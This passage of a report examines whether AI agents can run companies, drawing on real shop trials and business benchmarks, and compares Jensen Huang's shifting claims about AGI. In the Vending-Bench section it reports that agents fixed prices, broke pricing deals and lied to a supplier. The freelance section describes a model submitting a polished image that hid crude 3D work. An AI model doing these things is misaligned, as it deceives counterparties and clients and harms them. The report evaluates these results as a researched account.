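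Luna also probably did not make all the decisions itself. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve them. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI "that has a checklist." Carson sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off.

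In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. Dismissing someone is a real management decision, but a competent manager would probably have dealt with the lateness much earlier.

The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself. Landymore (2026) writes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised jobs on LinkedIn. It also interviewed applicants by phone, according to Fortune. Baristas made the coffee and took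 instructions from Mona through Slack.

Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

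After less than a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had under $5,000 of its budget left. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) says much of the money went on one-time set-up costs, which is more likely because even 6,000 napkins cost little. By November, set-up costs could no longer explain much of the café's poor results. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as customers had spent.

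Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's odd orders to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no memory of it. Luna's forgotten policy may have had a similar cause. This weakness shows up quickly in a business, because a sensible order depends on what the shop bought last week.

Neither trial had a comparable shop with a human manager, and plenty of people lose money on a new café, so the losses don't prove that Luna and Mona were worse than an inexperienced owner. Running huge numbers of agents and waiting for one lucky success makes sense only if each attempt costs very little, but Luna used up $40,000 in five months. An app would be far cheaper to try because it needs no lease or shop assistants, but its agent would still consume tokens even if nobody bought anything.

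In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser so they can run other people's businesses. It opened as a research preview with a waiting list. Trials in businesses that already have customers would help separate bad management from the ordinary difficulty of opening a shop.

### Simulated companies

Simulations let researchers repeat a trial many times without losing real money. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, far more than the top models make.

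Andon Labs has also made models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure cannot be fairly compared with the $63,000 estimate, because competition holds down prices.

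Some of the agents' methods would be illegal in a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors, then sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better but performed worse than its predecessors. A high balance is therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a lawful business.

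*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a test much closer to Fridman's. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It writes code to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and search 19 tables of company records. It must infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay from sales, cancellations and complaints. Meanwhile competitors improve their products and the economy changes. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if the company goes bankrupt.

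Sixteen models had three attempts each. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model | Cash at end of best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
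| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |
| Fixed rules, with no language model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Even in their best runs, 13 of the 16 models finished with less than the $1 million they started with. The best runs of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were impressive, but neither model was reliable. Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190.

No model beat a simple program that kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried different versions of the program and reported the best one, whereas each model had only three attempts.

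Two of the three profitable runs ended with no customers. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early on but had none by the middle of the simulation, and Sol had lost all of its customers by day 420. Both kept cash from the early boom. They resemble, on a much smaller scale, the kind of short-lived company Huang described to Fridman. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week, which is better evidence that an agent can keep a company running after starting it.

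Chen and colleagues estimate that a company in their simulated market could finish with at most about $2.2 billion. A billion-dollar result was therefore possible in principle, but Fable 5's best run reached less than 0.6% of that maximum. The software around the model also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than with the researchers' own simple software, and Sol did worse in Codex. An OpenClaw agent running the same model could therefore get quite different results.

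*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) covers a narrower part of the job, using a benchmark that is also called CEO-Bench. An agent acting as chief executive hears from four advisers with conflicting views, then decides how to reallocate the company's resources. The five models tested could generally produce plans that obeyed the constraints, but they had more difficulty judging how bold to be. The more deeply they engaged with the advisers' disagreements, the more cautious their plans became. Such an agent would probably avoid a choice like Huang's decision to put CUDA on every gaming chip.

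Tests of AI agents as executives often begin with an existing company. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the agent manages the finances of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The simulation is a demanding test of running a company because it lasts 11 years, long enough to include recessions, but the agent doesn't have to find the first customer.

### Freelance and tax work

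An agent could also earn money by doing jobs for clients, as Huang said people's claws were already doing in China. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

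When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%.

Fable 5 could use up to 24 hours and $150 of computing on each project. If a client paid $600 for each acceptable result and nothing for the rest, Fable 5 would take in about $95 per attempt on average. It would lose money if every attempt used the full $150, though it could make a profit by choosing projects it was good at. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding clients, since the test supplies the projects.

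Agents had trouble judging the work too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. An agent running a company would face the same problem whenever it checked another agent's work.

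A project's length was a poor predictor of whether an agent would succeed. Models were no worse at projects that had taken professionals longer, and sometimes slightly better. An agent may easily complete a long design job but be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. This seriously limits the use of METR's time horizons as a guide to business, where much of the work is unlike the software tasks METR mostly measures.

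More recent models still fail most attempts at some professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* asks agents to examine a client's tax records, find problems the client may have missed and prepare reliable tax work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. An attempt must meet 95% of the marking criteria to pass, so many failed attempts may be mostly good, but they could still contain a costly mistake for the client.

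### Claims of a billion-dollar company

Gil Luria told Roytburg in September that an AI-built billion-dollar business was still "a hypothetical", whether built by an agent alone or by one person with AI. Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the best-known candidate for a one-person company, but it had other staff and a partner company, and its widely cited $1.8 billion figure was projected sales, not a valuation.

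Luna and Mona are better candidates for an agent that runs a company alone, though both relied on human staff and Andon Labs supplied the money. Their businesses are tiny and lose money. None of these businesses gives reason to revise Luria's remark in December 2026. An unreported success is possible but would be hard to keep secret, because a $1 billion valuation usually depends on investors who have good reasons to announce it.

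### What agents had shown by December 2026

Starting a company is the part of Fridman's test with the best real-world evidence. Mona arranged permits and suppliers, and both of Andon Labs' agents hired staff. They used someone else's capital, and in San Francisco the founders had already signed the lease. The hiring also counts as building a team in a limited sense, but neither agent has built an organisation with departments and managers.

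Agents can sell when the buyers are already there. Claudius had a captive market of Anthropic employees. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents made offers and closed deals on behalf of staff without asking anyone for approval, and one of the four versions of the market led to real exchanges of goods. Agents have done much worse at finding customers, as the nearly empty shop and café show. Fridman's company would need an enormous number of customers or a few very rich ones.

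There is less evidence of innovation. In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, an agent called Clothius designed custom merchandise. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it, and several of its products made a decent profit. But customers had asked for this kind of merchandise, and customizing a familiar product is far easier than inventing something that a large market wants.

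AI agents have grown businesses mainly in simulations, and they became much better at it during 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was available when Huang spoke, turned NovaMind's $1 million into $38,000 in its best run. Fable 5 later turned the same sum into $12.6 million. Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from early 2026, so the improvement since March may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The Remote Labor Index did include Opus 4.6, which scored 4.17%, about a quarter of Fable 5's result.

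Huang's claim that an AI agent could possibly build a billion-dollar company was therefore easier to defend in December than in March, especially if the company could make money quickly and then lose its customers. No agent had yet built one, so his claim that AGI had been "achieved" still lacked an example. The published results from CEO-Bench and the Remote Labor Index predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what agents could do by the end of the year, but higher scores would not show that an agent had built such a company.

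## Huang's other statements on AGI, from 2023 to 2026

Huang said that AGI existed both before and after the March interview. He had answered questions about it in public since at least November 2023, and his standard for it kept changing. At first he would name a date only after settling on a definition, but by September 2026 he was announcing AGI without defining it.

### Passing human tests

On 29 November 2023, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Huang whether he expected AGI within ten years. Huang said yes, "depending on how you define it", according to Business Insider. He then defined AGI as software that could take many tests of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human", and by that definition he expected it within five years, according to Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive'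 AI comes with caveats*.

Huang also said AI was very good at perception, but "We can't reason yet." On how long reasoning would take, he said only "We'll see", according to the Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*.

He made a similar forecast at Stanford University on 1 March 2024. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, a Reuters report (Nellis, 2024), says Huang thought the answer depended largely on how one defined the goal. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), published by the event's host, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports his prediction that in as little as five years AI could pass every test a human takes, including highly specialised medical licensing exams. That is a tougher requirement than the one he set in 2023, which was to do about as well as a normal person. He wasn't sure whether AI would ever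 mimic the human mind, and said that to have true AGI "you need to know what the definition of success is."

Fridman presumably had remarks like these in mind when he raised the point about definitions in March 2026.

The two forecasts are the easiest of Huang's statements to check, because each has a standard and a deadline, November 2028 for the first and March 2029 for the second. Their weakness is that they rely on exams, which are designed for people. A bar exam can leave out many abilities, such as remembering a client from one week to the next, because examiners can safely assume that any person who passes has them. An AI with GPT-5's poor long-term memory could pass every exam and still be unable to do the job.

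### "Already there" in London

Huang first abandoned his five-year forecast for AGI on 6 November 2025, four and a half months before the Fridman interview came out. He was at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit in London with five other winners of an engineering prize. Madhumita Murgia, the newspaper's AI editor, asked each of them how many years machines would take to match the intelligence of a human "or even a clever animal like an octopus".

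According to a transcript from The Singju Post, Huang said there was already enough general intelligence to produce an enormous number of useful applications. He said "we're already there", but added that "it doesn't matter" because the question was "a bit of an academic question". When Murgia asked if his answer was therefore "now", he replied, "Yeah. You decide." PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways*, which cites the Financial Times, reports the remark about useful applications in nearly the same words.

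It is hard to know what level of intelligence Huang thought AI had reached. Murgia's question covered both people and octopuses, and the only standard he mentioned was usefulness. Software can be useful without being anywhere near as intelligent as a person. He had also said earlier in the discussion that "we still have a lot of technology to develop yet".

Others on the panel were more specific. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested asking when a machine would always win a debate with a person, which he thought would happen within 20 years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there were still no robots nearly as smart as a cat, and that human-level intelligence would take a few more breakthroughs. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, agreed with Huang that it was the wrong question, because he saw the goal as helping people, not replacing them.

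### God AI

Two months later Huang seemed to put highly capable AI much further away. "I guess someday we will have God AI," he said, as quoted by PC Gamer, and he guessed that the wait would be on "biblical scales" or "galactic scales". He was speaking to Sarah Guo and Elad Gil on the No Priors podcast, in the episode *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative*, released on 8 January 2026.

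Huang described God AI as an AI that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". No person can do that, so an AI could match people at every kind of thinking and still fall far short of God AI. He can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AGI exists and that God AI is a very long way off.

Huang brought up God AI during an argument about policy. Guo had described the view that one company would build a single model that did everything, and that the United States should not give this crown jewel away to other countries. Huang called the idea unhelpful. He said that if governments really expected God AI soon, making policy would be pointless, because the AI would be clever enough to get around any rule. Meanwhile, he added, every industry needed ordinary AI "next week, next year, next decade".

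Huang also said in the episode that the industry had now "solved reasoning", which removed the obstacle to AGI he had named in 2023. He expected AI companies to specialise in areas such as coding or consumer products, because a model no longer had to be good at everything to be valuable. If he is right, the most profitable AI may not be the most general, and a company could do very well without trying to build AGI.

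### The August earnings call

On 26 August 2026, Huang answered investors' questions about Nvidia's results. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, noted that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year. He also mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, and asked what both would mean for demand for Nvidia's products.

Huang said demand would grow even faster. He expected Nvidia, with roughly 40,000 employees, to have 400,000 or even 4 million agents one day, all running continuously. He then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point," according to the transcript, Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). What mattered, he said, was that AI did useful work, that companies made a profit on the tokens it produced, and that more computing power would bring more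 profit.

The phrase "for many tasks" removes most of the "general" from "artificial general intelligence." Chess programs have been better than people at one task for decades, and a system that is better at many tasks is general only if those tasks cover most of what people can do. Huang did not say how many tasks he meant or which ones.

Huang used the term "recursive self-improvement" just as loosely, again applying it to something that agents could already do. He said AI was already "kind of recursive" because an agent can reflect on a finished job and update a file of instructions for next time. This makes the agent better at similar jobs but leaves the underlying model unchanged. Researchers who worry about recursive self-improvement mean something much more powerful, in which AI systems design and train their successors.

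### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. On Sunday 6 September, eleven days after calling the AGI milestone senseless, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on the model. Revell (2026) covered this for Fox Business in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the post had more than 10 million views by Monday morning.

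Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller is chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang credited Astra and wrote that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with "400K GPUs coming online next". Roytburg reports that Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number at 300,000.

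Even the corrected figure of 100,000 was unclear. It could have meant GPUs or racks, because Huang also mentioned NVLink72, Nvidia's system for joining 72 GPUs in one rack. The Next Web points out that 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs, while 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. Huang almost certainly meant GPUs, since Axios reports that OpenAI itself put the training run at more than 100,000 GPUs.

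Huang gave no definition of AGI, and unlike in March, he had no interviewer to supply one. He did not mention the billion-dollar company or add a caveat, though each of his earlier claims about AGI had come with at least one caveat. His statement was a congratulatory reply on social media, which is a poor place for a careful definition, though he did include the number of chips.

Journalists counted Huang's AGI declarations differently. TechSpot called this one his second of 2026, after the one in March, while Roytburg wrote that he had already made two. The total depends on whether "we're already there" and "for many tasks" count as declarations.

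### Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, first tested them on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. People can solve all of the games.

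ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the software behind the model's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to select what to record in notes and carried only those notes forward. In the other, it could use OpenAI's own memory features, which kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

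Astra's score depended far more on the set-up than on its reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. In the standard set-up, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It was also cheaper to run with OpenAI's features, at about $19,000 for the best result compared with $26,000 in the standard set-up.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the extra software, known as a harness. The software preserved reasoning that Astra had done itself, and people playing the games also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The higher score is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do as a working product. The lower score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which Astra did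 not do.

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after it learned to finish the games.

This was much better evidence than anything Huang had offered Fridman in March. It also fits his 2023 definition, which required an AI to produce test results competitive with a normal person's. He could have written that AGI had arrived by that definition, two years ahead of his own deadline, leaving critics to argue about whether the tests were broad enough. One set of puzzle games would have been a start, though he had described a large collection of tests.

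ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI," and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of that, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of real life. The foundation's work is measuring what AI still can't do, so it has some interest in concluding that AGI hasn't arrived. But it had said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra won.

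Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and "a meaningful step change". Some of the other figures in that post are less dependable. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that five of them changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within days.

### OpenAI's more cautious view

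OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more careful than Huang at Astra's launch. He presented AGI as a personal belief and also hedged his wording, saying "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Brockman told reporters that "it might be about this model" when discussing whether people would one day see Astra as the moment AGI arrived, then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web reports that OpenAI's official account did not use the term in its launch posts.

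Brockman therefore left some doubt about which model deserved the credit. Huang named the model without qualification, even though Brockman's company, not Nvidia, had built it.

A few hours before Huang's post, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that "This is a time that calls for extreme caution" and believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking that it does. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, which Pachocki reported was becoming less reliable. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

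Pachocki did not dispute that Astra was extraordinary. The essay describes machine intelligence as "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", but it does not call Astra AGI. It also gives a good reason for caring less about the label. Machine and human intelligence come from different processes, so they are hard to compare directly, and an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough ways, even if it doesn't match them in every way. Huang had also called the milestone unimportant, in November and August, but his reason was that AI was already useful and profitable.

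The two men disagree most about the future. Huang had said in January that God AI would not arrive within a year and was probably unimaginably far away. Pachocki expects AI's abilities to jump at least as much in the next few years as they did in the latest advances, with AI doing more and more of its own development. Later in September, Huang told CBS News that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", despite warnings from other industry leaders (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*).

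### Huang's financial interest

Many people thought Huang had an obvious commercial reason to announce AGI. Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive, and TechSpot wrote that he sounded as if he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* made the same complaint under the line "The CEO who cried AGI?" But Hunter Horsley, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called him the "most credible referee".

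Nvidia has a very large financial interest in OpenAI's success. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and The Next Web puts its total holdings in its own customers at $99 billion. Its sales to OpenAI matter even more than its shares. On the August call, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. She added that Nvidia could earn about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell systems and $40 billion from the newer Vera Rubin. At those rates, 12 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion to $480 billion.

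The accusation that Huang was trying to sell chips is nevertheless a little off target, because Nvidia already could not make enough to meet demand, and one more enthusiastic post would hardly have increased its sales. Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% the following year, but that Nvidia could supply only about 70%, and that shortages would last at least until the end of its 2028 financial year.

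A more plausible motive is to increase lenders' confidence. Kress said the leading AI companies were growing faster than their finances could support and needed outside money to pay for data centres. Nvidia had arranged partnerships with six large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion, and had promised to back some of the borrowing. Kress acknowledged some would call this "circular financing", since Nvidia was helping its customers to buy its products, but argued that demand was real and that other customers could use the equipment if a deal failed. Lenders will find such deals more attractive if they believe the borrower has just built AGI. The same goes for Crusoe, which was raising about $3 billion when Lochmiller made his remark about Abilene.

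The Next Web lists most of these interests, then adds, "None of that makes the claim false." This is right, because people often have a financial interest in things that are true, and Huang knows far more about AI than most of his critics.

A motive does make his word weaker evidence, though. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI, and that Huang would announce it 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. His announcement should raise your estimate only to about 27%. The same announcement from a tester who would make it 90% of the time if the model were AGI, but only 10% of the time if it weren't, should raise it to about 69%. These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that everyone agrees on what AGI is, which makes Huang's post look like stronger evidence than it is.

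Huang has used this kind of argument against others. In January he said that chief executives who lobby governments to regulate AI have "clearly deeply conflicted" intentions, because they are speaking up for their own companies. By that standard, there is also reason for caution when a chip company's chief executive announces AGI.

However, Huang's motives are a poor guide to what he will say. Playing down God AI in January helped Nvidia by weakening the case for restricting exports and open models, while playing up Astra in September helped it by encouraging investors. Since a critic can find a financial reason for either, the better objection to the September post is that Huang gave no definition for anyone to test.

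### Share prices

Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the March interview and 2% on Tuesday 8 September, the first day of US trading after Huang's post. Roytburg suggests that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI.

They may not have been reacting to him. Astra had come out the previous Thursday, so investors could trade on it on Friday, two days before he wrote anything. One of Nvidia's directors had also just filed to sell up to $1 billion of shares. Meanwhile, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, rose 2%. Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, told Roytburg that investors were responding to Astra by buying shares in the companies closest to OpenAI, and that traders often sell Nvidia to pay for them.

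Nvidia's shares could fall if investors became convinced that AGI was coming. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that AGI would speed up economic growth and so raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. A company that earns $10 a share every year forever is worth $200 a share if investors want a 5% return, but only $125 if they want 8%. Its profits would have to rise by 60% to keep the share price at $200.

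Halperin therefore prefers to watch real interest rates (rates after inflation) and expects them to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Halperin also cited a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. That suggests investors had expected more from the models.

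Interest rates are a better measure than one company's shares, but they reflect how much growth people expect, not whether a model meets a definition of AGI. Astra could match people at most kinds of thinking and still take years to affect the economy, while a much narrower AI could raise growth quickly if it were good at economically important work.

### The statements compared

Huang spoke about AGI itself on six of the occasions below. Three of those statements came with a definition of AGI, one of which was Fridman's. The January remark is about God AI, a much higher standard.

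| Date | Definition | Claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Results competitive with a normal person's on tests of basic intelligence | Within five years | AI could not yet reason |
| 1 March 2024 | Passing every test a human takes | In as little as five years | Depends on the definition; unsure whether AI would mimic the human mind |
| 6 November 2025 | None, beyond being useful | "We're already there" | "It doesn't matter" |
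| 8 January 2026 | God AI: supreme understanding of language, biology and physics | "Someday", on "biblical scales" | Unhelpful as a basis for policy |
| 23 March 2026 | Fridman's billion-dollar-company test | "I think we've achieved AGI" | The company need not last; zero percent chance of agents building Nvidia |
| 26 August 2026 | None | Achieved "for many tasks" | Such milestones are "kind of senseless" |
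| 6 September 2026 | None | "AGI has arrived" | None |
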